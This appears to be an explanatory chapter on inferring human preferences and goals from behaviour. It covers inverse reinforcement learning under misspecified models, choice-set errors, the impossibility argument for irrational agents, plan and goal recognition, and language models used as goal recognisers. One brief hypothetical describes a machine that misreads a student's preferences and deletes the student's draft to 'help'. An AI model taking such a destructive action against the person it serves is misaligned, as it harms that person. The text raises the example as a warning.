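People don't choose nearly optimally, but assuming that they do is still a sensible place to start. Banerjee and colleagues, who are trying to replace this assumption, say that it supports scalable algorithms and predictions that generalise. Researchers can't use a list of biases to predict behaviour on a new road until they work out which biases apply there and how strongly.

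Each correction to the model adds unknowns that can trade off against the reward, as the cyclist's belief about route B did with the time weight. The experiments mostly correct for one or two departures at a time, while real people presumably combine several. Sometimes the model needs little correction, as with the risk-neutral driver.

Much apparent irrationality also disappears once the observer can see the hidden influences that Rawat and Rust describe. The cyclist who avoids route B on Tuesdays may know that the bin lorry comes that day. Adding the day of the week to the state makes the choice look sensible, much as adding "carrying or not" did for the people in the workshop.

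That explanation is convincing because the observer can check it against the council's collection timetable. If the only evidence for a hidden variable is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, adding it only renames the error. For example, an observer could say that the cyclist was "in the mood for A" on every day they took A, but this would fit any record and predict nothing about tomorrow.

Even when an error is mislabelled as a preference, the model can predict well: the weights of 3 and 6.5 describe the mistaken cyclist perfectly as long as the mistake lasts. One way to test whether the weights are real preferences is to tell the cyclist that route B takes 7 minutes. If the cyclist had a false belief, they should start taking B on about 12% of days, but if the weights were their real preferences, they should keep taking it on about 1%.

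Alice's lunch is harder to interpret. An observer could keep assuming that she is rational by supposing that the second branch has better donuts, as some people did in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. This explains every step she took, but it also means that she made no mistake, so a machine built to help her would send her to the second branch every day. Asking her to order lunch a day ahead would help to distinguish this explanation from hyperbolic discounting, since she would order from the café if she discounted hyperbolically.

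Even that order would not show which choice the machine should respect. The hyperbolic model treats the undiscounted values as Alice's real preferences and her temptation to eat the donuts as an error. This seems right for the smoker who wants to quit, but less obviously right for someone who has walked past a donut store and changed her mind.

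## What a wrong model of the person does to the result, and whether it can be learned

Skalse and Abate point out that an exact account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Until such an account exists, every behavioural model will be wrong to some degree, so an observer needs to know which errors spoil the inferred reward.

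How much an error in the inferred reward matters depends partly on what the reward is used for. In the cyclist example, the detour avoids one hill but takes 2.5 minutes longer. Avoiding a hill is worth three minutes to the cyclist, so an observer who estimates 2.6 minutes, or even 10, will still correctly recommend the detour. The observer who overlooked the cyclist's false belief about route B estimated 2.2 minutes and wrongly advised against it.

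### Misjudging the noise

Some errors are harmless for almost any purpose. A wrong β, for example, rescales the cyclist's weights, but a hill still counts as much as three minutes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that whenever a person is Boltzmann-rational and the observer is wrong only about β, the inferred reward still ranks every policy in the right order. They also prove that no other error in the Boltzmann model is safe in this sense.

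β can differ from one person to the next, but it has to be the same in every situation a person faces. Suppose roadworks close route B one week and route A the next, and the cyclist sleeps badly in the second week, so that β falls from 1 to 0.5. The log ratio of A to C in the first week is 0.5, as before. The log ratio of C to B in the second week should be 1, but the extra noise halves it to 0.5. An observer who assumes a constant β gets

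0.5 = w_h − 2w_t and 0.5 = w_h − w_t

and concludes that w_t is 0. These weights pick the better route in both weeks, but they would also send the cyclist on an hour's detour to avoid one hill.

An observer who needs only the best policy can use a less accurate model of the person. The Boltzmann model is enough to find that policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The model that assumes perfect optimality doesn't tolerate any error, even by this weaker standard. Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between the two in how much error it tolerates.

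### A definition of robustness

These results treat an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow for degrees of error. Let f be the observer's behavioural model and g the rule the person really follows, both of which turn a reward into a policy. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

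1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The observer sees g(R₂) and infers R₁, so this limits the error in the result.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. This limits the ambiguity that would remain even if the model were right.
3. The person never follows a policy that f cannot produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

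They mostly use the STARC metric to measure the distance between rewards. They then prove that a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model is ε-robust if and only if, for every reward R, a person with reward R behaves just as the model predicts for some reward within ε of R. Any departure from the model must therefore look exactly like a small difference in reward.

The cyclist who believes that route B takes 12 minutes behaves exactly like a well-informed cyclist with weights of 3 and 6.5. If the three routes are the only options, the distance between those weights and the true ones is 0.11, which is small enough for many planners. But the condition applies to every reward the person might have. If a cyclist with the same false belief cared only about time, with weights of 1 and 0, the observer would infer weights of 6 and 10. The fitted reward would rank route B last when it is the best,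 and the distance would be 0.81.

### Tiny errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly right model of behaviour guarantees a nearly right reward only if very different rewards produce clearly different behaviour. Neither the Boltzmann model nor maximum causal entropy meets this requirement when the reward can be any function.

For example, a nearly indifferent cyclist with weights of 0.005 and 0.015 takes A on 33.6% of days, C on 33.4% and B on 33.1%. Reversing both signs swaps the shares for A and B to within a tenth of a point, so an error of half a percentage point can turn the fitted reward into its opposite. For the original cyclist, moving half a point from A to B changes the value of a hill only from 3 minutes to 3.05. The theorem is a serious warning about people whose choices are close to random, but it doesn't mean that every small error is dangerous.

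More surprisingly, they show that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, no standard model can guarantee that the inferred and true rewards are closer than 0.5, a distance at which they have little in common. The same is true of the transition probabilities. The proof for the discount factor relies on potential-based shaping, which stops cancelling out when that factor changes.

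There is much less room for this when the reward depends only on minutes and hills. Suppose the cyclist choosing between the river and the hill road discounts the second leg by 10%, and the observer assumes no discounting. The observer then infers that the hill leg is worse by 0.9 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of rewards could remove some of their worst cases, but the true reward has to be in the set.

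### Worst cases and typical cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a worst case. When the possible actions form a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, they show that for any record of behaviour and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour in every state is as close as one likes to what the model predicts, but whose true reward is far from the fitted one.

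The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In the illustration, the record has a single action, and people with certain unusual rewards favour a tiny window around it by a factor of a billion. If the window is narrow enough, overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes strong evidence for a reward that inference with the wrong model misses. Real people have no reason to favour the recorded actions in this way.

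Their more hopeful result applies when the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as the reward weights θ change, with a curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Improving the model reduces D and so tightens the limit on the error.

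They also show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. The limits are loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the limit on D is 80, while the cyclist's real choices differ from picking routes at random by only 0.15.

The apparent conflict with the theorem about discount factors comes from the two groups' different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems. They also object that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike, and that nobody has shown the curvature condition to be typical. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

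In their simulations, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The observer had to infer the pad's position using a model of the player, which the researchers changed step by step from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model changed. It had to end up small because the final model had generated the data, so the useful finding is that it never jumped along the way. However, each test had only one unknown number, and a reward with many weights gives errors more room to offset one another.

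Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with larger biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some were short-sighted, for example, and others overestimated their control over chance events. In 20 small random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards, an observer who knew the exact bias often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, but only at certain strengths.

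In one driving example, short-sighted drivers reveal more about their preferences than drivers who plan far ahead. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, which reveals the preference. Given four candidate rewards, the observer typically assigned the true one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven steps ahead. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the probability was 50%.

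Chan and colleagues found that an observer did very badly when it assumed Boltzmann-rational choice for people with other biases. Its inferred probabilities were sometimes worse than the prior, and in those cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another, was often much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. A rough model of the right bias therefore seems more useful than a precise model of noise, at least when one bias dominates.

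### The wrong list of options

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the cyclist has never heard of route A, so takes C on 73% of days and B on 27%. An observer who thinks the cyclist rejected A has to explain why they turn down a flat ride every day. The fit keeps improving as the time weight grows, however large it gets, and the estimated value of a hill falls towards one minute instead of three.

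Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

They tested this on four 20-by-20 grids, where a simulated person demonstrated a path to a goal while avoiding lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and regret is the reward lost because the robot was wrong about the options. Each row averages 24 randomly generated cases.

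| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | 0.00 |
| All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.06 |

In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. The robot then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they really want. A few extreme cases account for much of that average regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, and the median was zero in every row.

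Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person considered a long list of options, because the worst errors occur only when the robot's list leaves out some of the person's options. This seems sensible, but it wouldn't help the cyclist who doesn't know about route A. They also tested a more natural mistake, in which the person thought every path had to end at the goal, while the robot assumed they had considered stopping elsewhere. This mistake led to a regret of 0.67.

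### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the model

An observer could try to infer the behavioural model along with the reward, instead of choosing the model in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

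Three very different cyclists could produce the same record:

- A rational cyclist dislikes minutes and hills, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5, and favours the routes with the highest value.
- An anti-rational cyclist enjoys long, hilly rides, with weights of −0.5 and −1.5, but favours the routes with the lowest value.
- A cyclist with no preferences follows a fixed rule that happens to give the same shares.

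Watching a cyclist on new roads doesn't reveal why they avoid hills. A cyclist who likes hills but always picks the route they like least behaves exactly like one who dislikes hills and picks the route they like most. So does a cyclist who ignores their preferences and follows a fixed rule, since the rule can cover every road. If an assistant wrongly concluded that a cyclist who dislikes hills was the first kind, it would send them up every hill. Without assumptions about how people choose actions given their rewards, no policy is safe for the assistant, because under some reward that fits the behaviour its loss is at least half of the worst possible.

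Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other to get the behaviour. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
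2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to define a planner that always produces it and a reward of zero. This pair is about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple.
4. The account that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

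The first three steps are proofs, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it comes from experiments in which the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include such details. But even if the fourth step is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to choose between a reward and its opposite.

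The fixed rule need not be much more complex than a pair of weights, because it doesn't have to be written as a huge table of responses. Its shortest program could weigh minutes and hills internally, just as the rational cyclist does, with the result labelled a habit. Preferring simpler explanations can therefore reveal the pattern in the behaviour without showing which part of it the person wants.

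### Adding assumptions about what people want

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

One such assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. This rules out the anti-rational cyclist, but it doesn't settle cases where more than one explanation is plausible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. A machine that attributes the missed deadline to impatience instead might infer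 that the student enjoys writing at night, and could then try to help by deleting the draft so that the student can write it again.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the person is a no-regret learner. This weak assumption is enough to identify the learner's favourite option, but not how strongly they prefer it. For learners whose choices stay noisy, the researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer can learn to predict those choices with an average error that shrinks towards zero.

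### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

Another approach is to watch people do tasks whose reward the observer already knows, as with the cyclist's race. Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn any bias from examples without being told in advance what the bias might be. A second version, without known rewards, started from a planner trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and its estimate of the rewards together.

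The twelve simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids. Six always took the action they thought best, and the other six had the same planning habits with Boltzmann noise added. One in each group was unbiased apart from any noise. The table shows the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
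|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assuming optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assuming Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Planner learned with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues were disappointed, because the neural planner's inaccuracy hurt the results more than learning the bias helped. With an optimal demonstrator, for example, the exact planner earned 98% and the planner learned from known rewards earned 87%. Their full results look better for learning, since the exact planner did very badly with noisy demonstrators. An observer who doesn't know whether the demonstrator is noisy would do better with either of the learned planners that didn't start from scratch.

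The planner with no starting assumption confirms Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. It predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions in grids with rearranged walls, compared with 62% for the planner learned from known rewards. But the reward it inferred was almost useless to any other planner. The planner and its reward worked well only together, so predicting behaviour correctly, even in a changed environment, doesn't show that the inferred reward is right.

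Learning from known rewards also requires the bias to be the same in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. Someone also has to know the rewards. Researchers who measure real people's rewards have to make assumptions about those people's biases, and the test will not reveal whether those assumptions are wrong. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for this reason. Telling the cyclist to win a race makes the reward fairly certain, but researchers still have to assume that the cyclist is trying to win.

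### Asking people

An observer could also ask the person. Suppose the cyclist who is wrong about route B says that a hill is as bad as three minutes. This gives the missing equation, w_h = 3w_t. Together with the record, it correctly gives w_t = 0.5, w_h = 1.5 and the cyclist's belief that route B takes 12 minutes.

The result is sensitive to the cyclist's answer, though. If the cyclist says two and a half minutes, the same equations give weights of 1 and 2.5 and a believed time of 9 minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's statements about their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

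Their impossibility argument also applies to speech, because talking is another kind of behaviour. An anti-rational cyclist who loves hills would also say "I hate hills". To use the answer, an observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, and needs some idea of what else the cyclist might have said. Most people would accept that assumption more readily than the assumption that cyclists choose routes by the Boltzmann formula. Speech and route choices also tend to mislead in different ways, so an observer can use each to check the other.

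### Warning signs of a wrong model

Some signs of a wrong behavioural model show up in the fitting, and others take a small experiment to find:

- The person does something that the model treats as impossible or extremely unlikely. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot switch to a safe default when this happens. It could also ask the person which options they considered.
- A weight has an implausible sign, or keeps growing the longer the fitting runs. Check for an option that the person didn't know about.
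- The fitted trade-offs differ between weeks, places or levels of tiredness, although the person's tastes should be the same. The noise may be changing.
- The trade-offs change a lot when the modeller tries other reasonable discount factors or transition probabilities.
- Recorded choices are close to evenly split, so that moving a few trips from one option to another reverses the result.
- The model's mistakes lean in one direction. For example, it keeps predicting that people will leave earlier than they do.
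- A flexible model predicts actions very well, but a separate planner using its reward does something absurd.
- The reward disagrees with what the person says, or the person's behaviour changes when someone corrects a fact that the model assumed they knew.
- The method fails on simulated people. Before using real data, the modeller can simulate people with a known reward and a plausible bias, then check whether the method recovers that reward.

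## Predicting a partner's goal while the partner is still acting

To keep out of the person's way, the workshop robot has to infer their goal before they reach it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List the goals the person might have.
2. Give each goal a prior probability, based on past behaviour if there are records and equal for all goals if there are none.
3. Compute the lowest cost of reaching each goal from the starting point.
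4. After each action, compute the lowest cost of reaching each goal from the new position, and update the probabilities.
5. Act when one goal is probable enough to justify the action.

### The goal posterior

The update in step 4 gives each goal g a score:

score(g) = P(g) × exp(−β × extra cost of g)

extra cost of g = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to g − lowest cost from the start to g

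Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior probability of each goal.

Suppose the person starts at (0, 0) on a larger workshop floor, with the workbench at (−4, 6) and the door at (4, 6). The coordinates give squares to the right, then squares ahead. Both goals are 10 steps away. The person takes two steps ahead, one left and one more ahead, reaching (−1, 3). The workbench is now 6 steps away, so this route to it takes 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 extra steps. The door is 8 steps away, so this route to it takes 4 + 8 − 10 = 2 extra steps. With equal priors and β at 1 per step, the probability that the workbench is the goal is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. With β at 0.5, it is 0.73.

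All of this evidence comes from the single step to the left, and a strong prior can outweigh it. If nine people in ten go to the door at lunchtime, the probability that the workbench is the goal is only 45% after the same walk at β = 1.

The score follows from Boltzmann-rational choice with ordinary optimal Q values, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × the number of steps it adds to the shortest path to the goal). A step along a shortest path adds 0, and a step away from the goal adds 2. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps sums these numbers in the exponent. Each intermediate square's distance to the goal is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the number of steps taken so far, plus the remaining distance to the goal, minus the distance from the start to the goal.

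The score leaves out the denominators of the Boltzmann formula. This makes no difference here, because at every point on this walk two directions lead towards each goal and two lead away. It would matter if there were also a sink straight ahead at (0, 6). Only one direction leads towards the sink, so a person heading for it steps ahead with probability 71%, compared with 44% for a person heading for either of the other two goals. After three steps ahead, the full formula gives the sink 68%, while the score gives each goal a third.

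To avoid a collision, the robot also needs to predict the person's next step. It can average the predictions for each goal, weighted by the goal's probability. At (−1, 3) with β at 1, the person has a 44% chance of stepping ahead, about 40% of stepping left, about 10% of stepping right and 6% of stepping back.

The more harm a mistake would do, the surer the robot should be before it helps. If helping with the wrong goal does k times as much harm as helping with the right one does good, the robot should help only when the probability that it has the right goal exceeds k/(k + 1). With k = 5, the threshold is 83%, so the robot should help at β = 1 and wait at β = 0.5.

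### Letting a planning program find the costs

Finding the best way to reach a goal in a kitchen or a computer network is a planning problem, whereas on an open floor anyone can count the steps. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used planning programs, which take a description of the possible actions and search for a sequence that reaches a goal. For each candidate goal, they compared the best plan overall with the best plan that includes the observed actions in order. If the two plans were equally good, they kept the goal.

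In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 moves, but only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 if the plan includes the observed moves, so the method rules out the other two. In tests with about 20 candidate words, about ten remained when the method saw 10% of the actions, about four when it saw 30%, and about two when it saw half.

The observed actions in these tests all came from optimal plans. If a person wastes one move, the method can rule out their actual goal, and the 2009 paper suggested weighting goals by extra cost instead. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* gave an example of a walker whose indirect path is not part of an optimal plan for any of six goals. The old method would reject all six, but the new one ranks them and, after 11 steps, favours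 the walker's actual goal.

The new method compares the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations with the lowest-cost plan that does not. If D is the first cost minus the second, the probability of the observations given the goal is 1/(1 + exp(βD)). For the person at (−1, 3), D is 0 for the workbench, because other shortest paths avoid the observed squares, and 2 for the door. At β = 1 the probabilities are 50% and 12%, which gives the workbench a posterior of 0.81 instead of 0.88. The method uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, whereas counting plans would give 1/4.

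Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including parcel deliveries and attacks on computer servers. With an optimal planner, the true goal was always among the top-ranked ones once the observer had seen half of the actions. But each block-stacking problem, where the goal was one of 20 possible words, required 40 runs of the planner and took 20 to 35 minutes. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but it never ranked the true word first after 10% of the actions, and did so only 73% of the time after all of them. The inference can therefore fail when the planner misjudges the costs, even if the probability formula is sound.

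Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, showed that inferring the goal of someone walking or driving takes much less computation. They replaced the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observations with the lowest-cost path from the start to the goal, as in the extra cost above. They proved that this changes the cost difference only when every optimal path to a goal passes through the observations. The sink straight ahead is an example, and Ramírez and Geffner had used a similar one to argue for their own formula. Masters and Sardina replied that the formula's advantage disappears once a goal has a second optimal path that avoids the observations. On maps of connected rooms, the original formula took four to 12 times as long as theirs.

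They also proved that ranking the goals requires only the starting point and the current position. The path so far adds the same amount to every goal's score, so it cancels when the goals are compared. An airport could therefore compute in advance where a particular boarding gate becomes the most likely destination, and watch only those places. However, someone who wanders for 20 steps before reaching (−1, 3) gets the same 88% as someone who walks there directly, although the wanderer may not be heading for either goal.

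### Costs learned from earlier behaviour

An observer who counts steps assumes that people care only about distance. IRL can supply more realistic costs, since the cost of an action is its reward with the sign reversed. Suppose an oil spill covers the third row of squares from directly ahead of the start to the right-hand wall. The observer has learned from earlier walks that people dislike crossing it as much as walking three extra steps. The lowest-cost route to the door now goes round the left end of the spill, which takes 12 steps and passes through (−1, 3). The extra cost of the door is 4 + 8 − 12 = 0, so the posterior is 50% for each goal. An observer who only counted steps would still give the workbench 88%.

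Ziebart and colleagues used this approach to predict where Pittsburgh taxis were going. They learned the cost of each road from 80% of the recorded routes, then applied Bayes' rule to the beginnings of 1,881 others. For a taxi that has driven from A to B, the probability of a destination is proportional to

P(destination) × (sum over routes from B of exp(−cost)) / (sum over routes from A of exp(−cost))

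where all the routes end at that destination. The goal score above is an approximation that keeps only the cheapest route in each sum. On the grid without the spill, there are 20 shortest ways to finish the walk to the workbench and 56 to finish the walk to the door. Counting all of these lowers the workbench's probability at β = 1 from 0.88 to 0.73, so the choice between one route and many can matter as much as halving β.

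After 10% of the trip, the probability-weighted average of the possible destinations was 6.7 km from the true one, and the single most probable destination was 11.2 km away. The best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes across a grid of map cells, was off by 7.7 km. After 90% of the trip, the average was off by 3.3 km with the learned costs and 3.7 km with Predestination. The learned costs helped most early on, and at 60% of the trip Predestination was slightly better. Averaging reduces the error in kilometres, but the average of two likely destinations may not be a likely destination itself.

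A robot without earlier records could try to learn the walker's reward during the walk. In *On-the-fly Learning and Monitoring of Partially Observed Navigation Plan*, Pulido, Fields and Barnes (2017) fitted a reward to the first half of simulated walks towards a known destination and predicted the second half. The errors grew quickly as the walkers strayed more often from their best route, which is unsurprising because the only data was half a walk.

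A cost function that predicts routes well may predict goals badly, even when it is learned from plenty of data. Suppose one model gives a recorded route a probability of 50% whichever goal the person has, while another gives it 20% under the true goal and 2% under the only alternative. Standard maximum-likelihood training would select the first model because it gives the route a higher probability, but that model can't distinguish between the goals. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, the second model gives the true goal a probability of 91%. *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions* therefore trains a maximum entropy model to maximise the probability of the correct goal, and reports better goal prediction on a pointing task and on recordings of everyday activities. The learned cost weights may describe what people want less accurately,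 because they are trained only to distinguish between goals.

### Comparison with human observers

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in a similar way. They showed 16 people animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated how likely it was that the alien had each goal in mind at an earlier point.

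The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. All four models used Boltzmann-rational planning and Bayes' rule, but they made different assumptions about goals. The table shows each model's correlation with the ratings.

| Assumption about the alien's goal | Rating the current goal | Rating an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal, possibly with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
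| Goal can change at any step | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Only the last move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model that uses only the last move does almost as well as the best one, because the last move usually suggests the same goal as the rest of the path. The two models' predictions differ when the early part of the path is informative but the latest part isn't. In some mazes, the alien went around a wall even though there was a shorter way to goal B through a gap in it. Its next moves suited A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely. In the last-move model, the two goals were about equally likely.

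The correlations in the second experiment were low partly because a model with one fixed goal produces the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers varied. These results are good evidence that inverse planning describes how people judge simple animations, but they don't show how often people or the models would be right about someone's real goal.

### Changes of mind and failed plans

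Suppose the person on the grid takes three steps ahead and three left, then remembers something and turns towards the door. After two steps right they are at (−1, 3), and the fixed-goal formula still gives the workbench a probability of 88%. The door becomes more likely only after the fourth step right.

Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, allow for a change of goal before every update:

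new P(g) ∝ P(latest action | g) × Σ over g′ of P(g | g′) × old P(g′)

Here P(g | g′) is the probability of switching from goal g′ to goal g. They set the total probability of switching to 10% per step. On the grid with β at 1, the door then has a probability of 88% after the two steps right. The disadvantage is that old evidence fades. The workbench has a probability of 88% after a single step left, but two uninformative steps forward reduce this to 74%.

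In a test of the method, 12 people who had never used a robotic arm steered one towards various objects with a joystick. One comparison method used the goal score with β set to 1 and assumed the goal stayed fixed. It tended to identify the goal earlier than the others, but when people changed their minds it often gave the wrong goal a high probability. In those trials, significantly better probabilities came from a version that allowed for goal changes and combined the arm's distance from each object with the person's joystick commands. The methods did not differ significantly in the share of time they were correct.

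The robot could also add its own commands to the person's. It gave no help until the most probable goal led the next by more than 30 percentage points, and it supplied at most 70% of the combined command. People finished faster and switched control modes less often with this help. But they always did the trials without help first and the trials with the fuller version of the help last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

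A person can also keep the same goal and follow a plan that fails. Suppose an aisle leads towards the door but is blocked at the far end. An observer who knows this calculates that entering the aisle wastes steps for either goal, and so learns nothing from it. But a person who enters because they haven't noticed the blockage is probably going to the door.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who plans only a limited way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Its algorithm tracks many possible pairs of goal and partial plan, extends the plans as it observes new actions, and discards pairs that no longer fit those actions. It inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL, including from behaviour with failures and backtracking. People often need help when they are going about something the wrong way, and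 this method lets a machine recognise what they are trying to do even then.

### False confidence and missing goals

If the observer assumes too high a β, it becomes too sure too early. Suppose the person's true β is 0.5 but the robot assumes 2. After one step left, the robot assigns a 98% probability to the workbench, but people who make that step go there only 73% of the time. A robot that waits for 95% certainty before moving into the path to the door would be in the way on about a quarter of these walks.

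Jain and Argall chose the β that minimised log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, on data from a pilot experiment. A simpler check is to count how many of the predictions made with about 90% confidence were right. The fitted β may still be too high for some situations, because one cause can affect several steps. If the person walks two squares left to get around a pallet that the robot can't detect, the robot at β = 1 treats the two steps as independent evidence and calculates that the workbench is 55 times as likely as the door.

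The robot can be even more falsely confident when the person's real goal is missing from its list. Suppose the person is walking to a shelf at (−4, 3) that isn't on the list. By the time they reach it, the robot gives the workbench a probability of more than 99.9%. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so the workbench only has to explain the walk better than the door does.

One remedy is to add a goal called "somewhere else", under which all four directions are equally likely. If this goal starts at a probability of 10% and the person takes three steps backwards, its probability rises to 89% at β = 1. Adding it wouldn't help with the shelf until the person stopped there, because every step towards the shelf is also a sensible step towards the workbench. A robot can also treat every place on the map as a possible goal, much as the taxi model spread its prior over the city,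 but then it needs more evidence before any one place stands out.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do in kitchens and workshops, so they might be able to suggest goals that a programmer would leave out. Recognising a goal from a list is an easier test than suggesting one. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of candidate goals, and some of the actions from a plan, with no examples or special training. The lists had about 14 candidates on average, and an answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true goal first, alone or tied.

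For comparison, the researchers used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The method ranks goals by the share of their landmarks already observed.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
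| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

When there is little evidence, the landmark method beats GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, by 39% to 28% on a measure that penalises extra guesses. Without that penalty, GPT-OSS-20B seems to do better, but it named 4.9 goals on average at that stage, while the landmark method named 1.3. With all the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B led on the penalised measure by 94% to 89%.

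GPT-4o hardly benefited from seeing more actions, and Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on its general knowledge instead of the evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. All four models were overconfident when they had seen few actions, and they tended to overlook goals in the middle of the list.

Some of these failures may come from the test's design. The prompt required scores before any explanation, and it didn't include a warning that actions could be missing from the middle of the sequence. Some of Qwen's answers dismissed such sequences as impossible. GPT-OSS also generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. That difference could explain why GPT-OSS, the smaller model, did better, so the results are weak evidence about which model has more knowledge of planning.

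Speed is another limitation for a robot that must respond to someone already moving. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds per problem and the landmark method about 3, while the walk to the workbench is only ten steps.

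## Planning actions that show a machine's goal

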